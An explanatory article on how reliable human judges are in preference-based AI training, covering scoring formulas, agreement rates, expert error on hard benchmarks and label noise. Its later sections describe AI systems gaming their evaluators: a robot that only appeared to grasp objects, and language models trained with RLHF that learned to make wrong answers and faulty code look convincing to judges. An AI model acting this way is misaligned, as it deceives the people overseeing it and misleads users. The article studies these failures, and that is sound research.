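# How Reliable Is Human Feedback on Hard and Contested Tasks?

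## What does preference-based training ask of human judges?

Preference-based training methods shape an AI model's behaviour using judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The appeal of preference-based training is mostly practical. Nobody can write a formula for a good explanation of a rental contract, and writing an ideal explanation by hand takes time and skill, but most people can read two explanations and say which is better. A judge is anyone whose comparison or rating serves as feedback, whether a crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user. An AI model in the same role is an AI judge.

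Every later step in preference-based training depends on the judges' choices being informative. They mostly are for simple requests, but it is less clear what a choice records when the judge cannot tell whether a proof is valid, or when the two answers take different sides on euthanasia.

### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the standard pipeline. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The team started with GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text, and trained it to imitate sample answers the contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer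 and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer.

In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Human judges therefore do less than the name "human feedback" suggests. They compare a limited sample of answers, and a model trained to imitate their judgments scores the rest.

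The method worked very well by its own measure, which was again the contractors' preferences. They preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values. Some later variants, most prominently direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly, but they rely on the same kind of human comparisons.

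### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer A a score rA and answer B a score rB. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two responses have equal scores, judges are equally likely to prefer either one. If judges prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and A's score must be higher by ln 3, about 1.10. At 90%, the odds are nine to one and the gap is ln 9, about 2.20. Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

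Judges' comparisons determine only the differences between outputs' scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics, point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so comparisons can show that A is better than B but not whether A is good. Pipelines seldom collect that information by other means. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that researchers mostly gave judges no way to answer that neither output was acceptable.

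The formula also treats how often people choose A as a measure of how much better A is. A 75% share gives a gap of 1.10 whether it comes from one wavering judge who leans towards A or from a crowd in which three quarters are certain of A and the rest are certain of B.

Treating such scores as a measure of quality therefore requires several assumptions. Each judge must have a preference between the two answers, and the task must capture it. All judges must share one scale, because the reward model fits a single score per answer no matter how many people compared them. Any departure from that scale must be random error, with no consistent direction, so that mistakes tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate.

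Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that this picture plausibly fits many routine comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, but doubt that it fits abstract criteria. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can be consistent from day to day and still disagree with the other two, because they are answering different questions. The instructions are at fault here, and better ones might resolve some of the disagreement.

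The condition about randomness is harder to meet. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Judges always recognise that outputs of type A are worth 1. Outputs of type B are worth 10, but judges notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise take them to be worth nothing. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model puts it ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Collecting more comparisons would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it, because the errors are systematic, meaning that many judges make mistakes in the same direction.

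### Three ways a choice can mislead

Suppose a user asks whether to take the car keys away from his father, who is 84, has mild dementia and still drives. Answer A advises taking them now and cites a crash rate for drivers with mild dementia. Answer B advises booking a driving test and letting the father keep driving if he passes.

If a judge picks answer A because of the crash rate it gives, not knowing that the figure is ten times too high, the judge has made a factual error. Anyone with the right statistics could show this.

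A second judge notices the incorrect figure and disregards it, but she has never thought about when a family may overrule an old man. She has to choose, so she picks A, though she might have picked B if it had come first. She has made no factual mistake, but her choice doesn't reflect a settled view, because she doesn't have one. Survey researchers call answers like this non-attitudes.

Two other judges know all the facts and have thought about such cases for years. One puts the safety of strangers on the road first, while the other gives more weight to the father's say over his own life. They choose differently, and more evidence would not make them agree. This is value disagreement, which would remain even if all judges knew the same facts and reasoned without mistakes.

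These four people leave the same kind of record in the training data, a prompt and two answers with one marked, but a developer should handle each case very differently. Better-informed judges would help with the crash rate but not with the last pair, where the outcome depends on whom the company happened to hire. Ghafouri and colleagues would leave out or give less weight to answers like those of the judge without a view, but it would be wrong to treat a sincere minority opinion that way.

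Casper and colleagues made most of these distinctions in 2023, in other terms. They sorted RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice within the method could address, and fundamental ones, which would take a different method to overcome. They classed carelessness, haste and badly chosen judges as tractable. They classed three problems as fundamental: people cannot evaluate difficult work well, "even given perfect information and extended time"; one person's shifting, context-dependent values are difficult to represent with a reward function; and a diverse society is impossible to represent with a single one. They admit that the line between the groups is soft, but their classification of these three problems has held up, because hiring more careful contractors would not solve any of them.

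### What published agreement rates can tell

The usual check on judges is their agreement rate, or how often two of them give the same verdict on the same pair of answers. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose judgements OpenAI kept out of training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Casper and colleagues found rates of 63% to 77% across three well-known pipelines from 2020 to 2022, counting agreement between judges and researchers as well as among judges.

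Agreement varies a good deal around these figures. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that preceded InstructGPT, reports that the researchers themselves agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest. Agreement rose to about 95% where they had talked the comparisons over. Some of that rise must come from people noticing what they had missed, but some may come from one person giving way, and the rate doesn't show how much each contributed. In the same project, taking the majority verdict of three hired judges raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least part of the original disagreement was random error.

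A developer cannot infer how accurate judges are from a 73% agreement rate alone, because very different groups of judges could produce it. If each judge independently picks the better answer with probability p, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a rate of 73% corresponds to a p of about 0.84 or 0.16. At 0.16, both judges usually pick the worse answer. The rate would also be 73% if 84% of judges firmly held one set of values and 16% held the opposite, or if all judges agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest.

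Expertise does not reliably raise agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to mental health messages, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers commonly treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most on replies about suicide and self-harm. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the sample was only three people. But in interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical philosophy that explained their ratings, so the disagreement looks much more like a difference in values than carelessness.

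Most major RLHF papers leave agreement statistics out of their methods sections, according to Jafari and colleagues, who cite Casper's inventory but give no count. Kirk and colleagues examined 50 papers on training language models with human feedback and found that nine properly documented who the judges were. Most used fewer than 100 people, and in one, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Outsiders know even less about commercial systems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes industrial practice as closed and lists as an open question whether developers treat disagreement between judges as noise or as a signal.

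### Where human judgement still decides

How much all this matters depends on whether the task is crisp or fuzzy. These are the usual terms, and they come from a November 2024 essay in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* by Leike, who had been one of the two team leads behind InstructGPT. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria of success, so that people can verify a result and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a theorem is an example. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies.

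A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Most people can recognise a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone could state the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish a further class of hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Human error can also affect crisp tasks, even though they have an answer. If a developer has people eyeball a proof when a program could check it, their errors go into the training data. Both pairs of terms are coarse, and the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that "hard to verify" groups together things with little in common. One commenter on the post expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest.

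For tasks with checkable answers, developers increasingly do without human judges. They reward the model when its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or when its code passes a set of tests. A standard like this, which is independent of the judges, is called an answer key. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, and in those cases developers still train on preference comparisons. In their own project, a recent example, human annotators with access to search engines and AI tools labelled a core set of comparisons under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled many more, guided by similar examples from the human set. A second stage, with no human annotation, extended the process to tens of millions of pairs, of which the team kept 26 million. The reward models were trained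 on these pairs using only the Bradley-Terry formula.

In preference-based training, a modest number of human decisions shapes a very large number of machine decisions. The human decisions concern questions that automatic checks cannot settle, such as whether a research proposal is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. There was no answer key, so the standard was the preferences of experienced researchers. Before these researchers had talked to one another, their estimated agreement was 53%.

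## Why do people misjudge difficult answers, and how often?

When two researchers disagree about a proposal and there is no answer key, nobody can tell which of them is wrong. To measure error, someone must first know the right answer. They can, for instance, insert a mistake into a true sentence and see who notices it. People miss many errors on tasks like this. Specialists do much better than outsiders, but they still miss a large share when the material is long and hard.

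The causes matter because the remedies differ. Hiring a chemist does little good if the chemist has ninety seconds.

### Missing knowledge

In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, intended to be questions that a clever person could not settle just by looking things up. People who had a PhD in the right field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the whole web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

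GPQA is obsolete as a test of AI. Scale Labs' web page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a later and harder test, lists GPQA among the benchmarks on which leading models match or exceed people. GPQA's human results still matter because the person judging an answer now often knows less than the model that wrote it.

Specialists' expertise is also narrower than their job titles suggest. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check the long, heavily referenced reports that AI research tools write. In a pilot, a doctoral-level annotator who worked on reinforcement learning for language models was often slow and error-prone when checking a report on retrieval, the technique of giving a model documents to consult. Retrieval specialists had the same trouble with reinforcement learning, although both subjects belong to the same area of computer science. Someone who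 had left retrieval for a neighbouring topic could struggle with the latest retrieval literature, and senior academics were often worse than doctoral students at catching fine details. These are impressions from the pilot, reported without figures. Long experience does not guarantee accurate judgement, particularly in fields where people seldom find out that they were wrong.

### Too little time

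Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of chatbot answers they checked for errors. The median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time the worker had to read the prompt and both answers, look for seven kinds of error and, according to the instructions, check the facts on Wikipedia or Google.

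Thorough checking takes far longer. Huang and colleagues' annotators spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims over several rounds, or roughly 25 minutes per claim. A single hard claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered across technical papers. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking 300 at that rate would take one person 125 hours, or more than three working weeks. In the pilot, people concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session went on.

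A developer who needs tens of thousands of comparisons cannot spend long on each, so some errors get into the training data because they would take too long to find.

### Seeing only part of the work

Even an expert with plenty of time can judge only what she is shown. In experiments that OpenAI described in 2017, people trained a robot to grasp objects by comparing short video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Watching the clips more carefully would not have helped much, because they did not show whether the robot was holding the object.

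When judges of written work can't see something they need, it is usually part of the evidence. They can confirm that every source a report cites supports the claim beside it, but a source may still be outdated or disputed, or the AI may have picked it from a literature that mostly contradicts the claim.

Huang and colleagues also tested automatic fact-checkers, which gives some idea of how much this matters. Four programs that all ran on GPT-4.1 and worked mainly from short search extracts judged between 52.5% and 58.5% of claims correctly. The team's own program, which reads the whole report and then looks for specific details in the documents it retrieves, judged 83.4% correctly. The programs differ in other ways and are not people, so this is indirect evidence about human judges.

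### Surface cues

When an answer is slow to check, judges rely on what they can see at a glance, such as fluency, length and a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by having five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, following style instructions that the judges could not see. One instruction asked for answers in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for short, simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms.

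Crowdworkers marked the errors they found in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding those where the model refused.

| Style the model was told to use | Crowdworkers' count | Authors' count |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
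| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported too few errors in answers of all three tones. The authors found errors in cautious answers at less than twice the crowdworkers' rate, but in assertive answers at eleven times their rate. The crowdworkers' reports also reversed the true ranking, in which assertive answers had the most errors and cautious answers the fewest. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

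Complex language mattered less. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, although the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. Difficult vocabulary did seem to make repetition harder to notice. Crowdworkers marked it in 3.2% of complex answers, while the authors marked it in 15.2%.

The authors' check is a weaker standard than a proper answer key, because they knew the hypothesis and admit that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Dividing 300 answers among five styles also leaves only about 60 for each, so any one figure in the right-hand column could be off by ten points, which is not enough to explain the gap for assertive answers.

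Carelessness doesn't explain these misjudgments either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed judges an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, and judges rated it below the answer shown beside it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Once judges had decided an answer was bad, they seem to have marked it down for unrelated faults too.

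People who notice an error may still misjudge the answer. In another part of the study, one group marked errors and a second group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but this does not prove that tone caused the higher scores, because good answers may sound more assured.

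People can also use cues from outside the answer, as when they rely on an AI's verdict or look mainly for evidence that fits their first impression.

### How specialists did on planted errors

The main experiment in *DeepFact* gave the judges most of the advantages that crowdworkers lack. The team recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author paper in the area they would judge. Each expert wrote six research questions in that area. AI research tools from OpenAI and Google and one open-source tool wrote reports answering the questions, and each expert kept the three reports they felt most confident checking. The experts knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

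The team picked about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong, and mixed in claims it already knew to be true or false. To make a false claim, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report, imitating mistakes they had seen AI tools make. They might attach a citation to the wrong finding, reverse cause and effect, merge two separate facts or drop a qualification. This takes little expertise because the researcher only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. For true claims, they chose narrow statements with an explicit citation, such as a particular statistic. A language model and then a person checked each one against its source. The test set contained 143 of these hidden claims, 120 of them false.

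Working without help, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, and they were confident in their verdicts.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so a judge who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts' score of 60.8% means they gave 87 correct verdicts. If they got all 23 true claims right, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they got every true claim wrong, they caught 87, or 73%. Specialists working in their own field, with money at stake, therefore missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

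An ordinary report contains far fewer errors to miss than this test did, so the experts' accuracy on one could be different. Of the test claims that the researchers had not altered, 27% were unsupported. There were also few experts. Fifteen reports at three per person implies five people, and a different five might have scored noticeably higher or lower. The result is still hard to dismiss, given how favourable the conditions were.

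GPQA's 65% and the 60.8% here can't be compared to show how accuracy changes with difficulty, because one group chose among four options and the other checked single sentences. The clearest comparison is within GPQA, where experts answered about two in three questions correctly and skilled non-experts scored not far above chance on the same questions.

### Errors in an expert answer key

Experts also make mistakes when they write the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 public questions for testing AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and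 anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading AI models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions.

This filter can let through questions with wrong official answers, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. Suppose that only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that practically all of those passed the filter. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 that passed, or 16%. A contributor who had made an honest mistake would have seen the models fail and concluded that the question was hard.

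Human review should have caught these cases, but the rules did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

The 29% figure comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. In 2025 it used one of its agents and independent specialists to examine the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers. According to Ríos's summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), FutureHouse also found that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation.

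One of the questions asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which scientists have only ever made a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect it to be a solid, that some doubt it would behave like a noble gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The contributor had found a question for which AI models did not give the official answer, but it isn't clear that the official answer was correct.

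The benchmark's own team then rechecked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the figure at about 18%. The two figures measure different things, though people often quote both as error rates. FutureHouse counted answers that conflicted with the literature, while the team counted questions on which its reviewers disagreed with the official answer, and the reviewers may sometimes have been wrong. The team also used a stricter standard for flagging questions. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough, its figure would have been 25%, so the counting rule accounts for seven of the eleven points between the audits. The different mix of questions, or chance, could easily account for the other four.

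Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba have since checked the entire test in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised questions include some where the team corrected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. About half of the 1,832 questions that did not pass at first had fully valid answers, which means that over a third of the whole test had an answer that was either wrong or impossible to verify.

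A judge who looks only at the final answer to a mathematics question can miss faulty reasoning. Among the questions that did not pass, 59.6% had a valid answer and 65.9% had a faulty worked solution. The two groups must overlap, so at least a quarter of these questions had a valid answer but a faulty solution.

Some corrections are debatable. One question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which a draft model generates text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the same model is used in both roles. The contributor answered that the rate is below 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is right for the algorithm in theory. Two competent people could agree on all the facts and still give different answers, because it is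 unclear whether the question is about the algorithm or the hardware.

After the team revised the wording or answers of some questions, AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on them, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14% to 52%. Many of the models' supposed mistakes were probably correct answers marked wrong under the original key. But the reviewers used AI models' repeated attempts to help find and repair suspect questions, which may have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give and so inflated the increase.

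A faulty answer key also limits what the test can measure. If 18% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score 82%, and could score higher only by repeating the mistakes. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new release of HLE-Rolling, a corrected version intended for when models reach this "noise ceiling".

### What more time or expertise would fix

More time would probably remove many of the errors in these studies. After the main experiment, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The experts then accepted the intended verdict on 99.3% of the claims, so they had the knowledge to recognise the errors once shown them. Accepting an explanation is easier than finding a mistake unaided, so extra time alone would have corrected fewer errors. In three further rounds, when the experts could weigh evidence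 that AI checkers had gathered, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. GPQA's experts also recognised some clear mistakes of their own in retrospect, and discounting these raises their score from 65% to 74%.

Extra time is a poor substitute for expertise. In GPQA, people from outside the field still did poorly after half an hour of searching. Adding annotators does not reliably supply the missing expertise either. In the *DeepFact* pilot, a second annotator whose specialty did not quite match the material often deferred to the first, which could raise the agreement rate without making the verdicts more accurate.

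Adding more judges would not cancel the effect of a confident tone, because the error is systematic. Slower and better-trained judges might do better. Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of trained and motivated annotators, and when they read carefully themselves, they found errors that the crowdworkers had missed.

Other errors would remain after both remedies. The people watching the robot needed a view from a second camera, which another hour with the same clip could not provide. The HLE audit left 689 questions uncertain even after using outside specialists, repeated attempts by AI models and a final internal review. Some of these questions may only need a specialist the team did not have. Others depend on unstated assumptions or on points that experts still dispute.

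Studies with an answer key probably make human error look easier to fix than it is. Someone had to know the answers to write the key, so some human expert can get nearly every item right. Casper and colleagues claim that people evaluate difficult work badly even with unlimited time, but that claim is mainly about tasks no expert can answer, and none of these experiments can test it.

### Checking one answer and comparing two

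Nearly all of these figures, including the error rates that Wen and colleagues measured before and after RLHF, come from people who answered a question or checked a single answer or claim. Preference-based training instead uses people's choices between two answers, and accuracy at one task does not translate directly into accuracy at the other.

Comparison can be easier. Suppose one of two answers contains a factual error and the other does not. The judge notices the error with probability d and never imagines one in the sound answer. If she notices it, she picks the sound answer, and if not, she tosses a coin. She then chooses correctly with probability

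d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

A judge who catches 53% of errors, the lower estimate for the *DeepFact* experts, and guesses after missing one would choose the better answer about 77% of the time. Even a judge who catches only 10% would be right 55% of the time, and with enough such judges, the majority would choose the better answer.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a judge who notices nothing wrong tosses a coin. If she instead picks the more confident answer, and the flawed answer is the more confident one, she chooses correctly only when she catches the error, so her accuracy is d. When d is 53%, she is barely better than chance, and when it is 10%, she picks the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

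There is less direct evidence on such choices. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues' study of programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. We can't tell from these percentages how often people chose the worse answer, because some of the ChatGPT answers they preferred may have been correct and some of the human-written ones may have been wrong.

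## What does training do with the judges' mistakes?

A reward model learns from judges' choices, including their mistakes. The harm depends mainly on whether those mistakes consistently favour the same kind of answer. Random errors make a preference look weaker than it is, but systematic errors can lead the reward model to score the worse answer higher, and the policy then learns to produce more answers like it.

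### Random and systematic errors in numbers

Suppose judges who pay attention prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but one label in five flips at random because someone clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. A's share in the data falls to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A's lead on the Bradley-Terry scale drops from 2.20 to about 1.05, but A stays ahead. A developer who knew the flip rate could recover the original 0.9, since (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) build a correction of this kind into training and show that it works in principle whenever fewer than half the labels flip. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are noisy. Nobody knows the rate for a particular dataset, so in practice they treat it as a setting to tune.

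Suppose that no labels flip at random, but 60% of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The right answer has about a one in six chance of winning a majority of ten comparisons, a chance below 2% with 100 comparisons, and practically no chance with 1,000.

### Why errors on hard items do more harm

Errors in real data are rarely spread evenly, because people make more of them on difficult items. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the better answer gets 80% of the labels on every pair, and the reward model can rank all the pairs correctly. The overall error rate would also be 20% if three quarters of the pairs were easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and the rest were hard, with 65% wrong. But the reward model would then learn the wrong order on every hard pair.

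Correcting for an average error rate makes this worse. On the hard pairs, 35% of the labels favor the better answer, and the formula above, with noise set to 20%, lowers that share to 25%.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. For each item, training minimises a weighted sum of the reward model's misfit to the right label and its misfit to wrong ones, with each weighted by how likely that kind of label is. When wrong labels are likely enough, they determine what the reward model learns.

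Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, a program that detects suspicious labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one (PKU-SafeRLHF), 39% in another (HH-RLHF) and 48% in a third (SHP). These percentages are not error rates, because Cleanlab looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and it can flag a sincere minority opinion or a non-attitude just as easily as a slip. It can also miss an error that most judges share, because the model may predict the same error.

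A similar problem limits noise-resistant training. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard method gives the most weight to pairs whose label strongly contradicts the model's current scores, and that these often include mislabelled pairs. Their method gives such pairs almost no weight, which is sensible if the contradicting labels are slips. But if most judges fell for a confident wrong answer, the contradicting label may have come from the one specialist who noticed the error, and the method would largely ignore her label.

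### Selecting for approval

Most of the answers a fairly good judge approves can be wrong if the task is hard enough for the model. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 answers are correct, she approves 450 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 31% of the approved answers are wrong. If only a tenth are correct, she approves 90 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, so 80% of the approved answers are wrong. Her approval still doubles the share of correct answers, from 10% to 20%, but a model trained to imitate the approved answers will mostly imitate wrong ones.

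Training also changes the answers. On the harder task the judge approves 45% of them, and the model can raise that rate in two ways. If it gets 20% of answers right instead of 10%, approval rises to 50%. If it still gets 10% right but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that she approves 50% of them instead of 40%, approval rises to 54%. When half the answers are correct to begin with, each of these ten-point changes raises approval by five points. Making wrong answers more convincing therefore raises approval more on harder tasks, because more of the answers are wrong.

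Training rewards a model for gaining the judges' approval, regardless of how it does so. Ten points of persuasiveness may be easier to gain than ten points of correctness. A small model may be unable to solve a hard problem at all, but it can easily learn a more assured tone.

### An experiment on misled judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody sets out to train a deceptive model. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.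 In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on users' choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that judges typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

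The judges then assessed answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
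| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The judges had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

The trained reading model was better at inventing or selecting evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 27% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

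As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained a model with true correctness as the reward. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The critique

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. Their article on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports two serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. Using GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, they found that 86% to 88% of the cut passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model also did not see the passage. It scored only a question, two possible answers and an argument, so it could reward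 an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

A model in that position can hardly learn to be correct. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

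This is strong evidence that the original setup was unrepresentative, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did no new study with human judges. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows whether training had made those wrong answers more convincing. Their results also don't quite support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not come back. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore have made some of the difference.

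The original team replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real judges cannot check a long text in a few minutes either. They conceded that leading labs could probably afford to train on full passages but said many other companies could not. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction. The reply is reasonable for the reward model, which can stand in for a judge with no time to read. It is much weaker for the model in training, because trying to answer correctly earns little extra reward when the model cannot see the evidence.

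The reading results therefore should not be cited as showing what ordinary RLHF does. They do show that a model trained against a reward that cannot check the facts gets better at misleading people who have the passage in front of them. The programming result is more reliable, but it also has problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it.

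### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically what happens when judges see only part of the work, as with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. They assumed that the AI has access to everything that happens, while the judge sees only a record such as a log file. She forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the record that looks better on average given that belief. In this model, standard RLHF produces the policy whose records look best to her.

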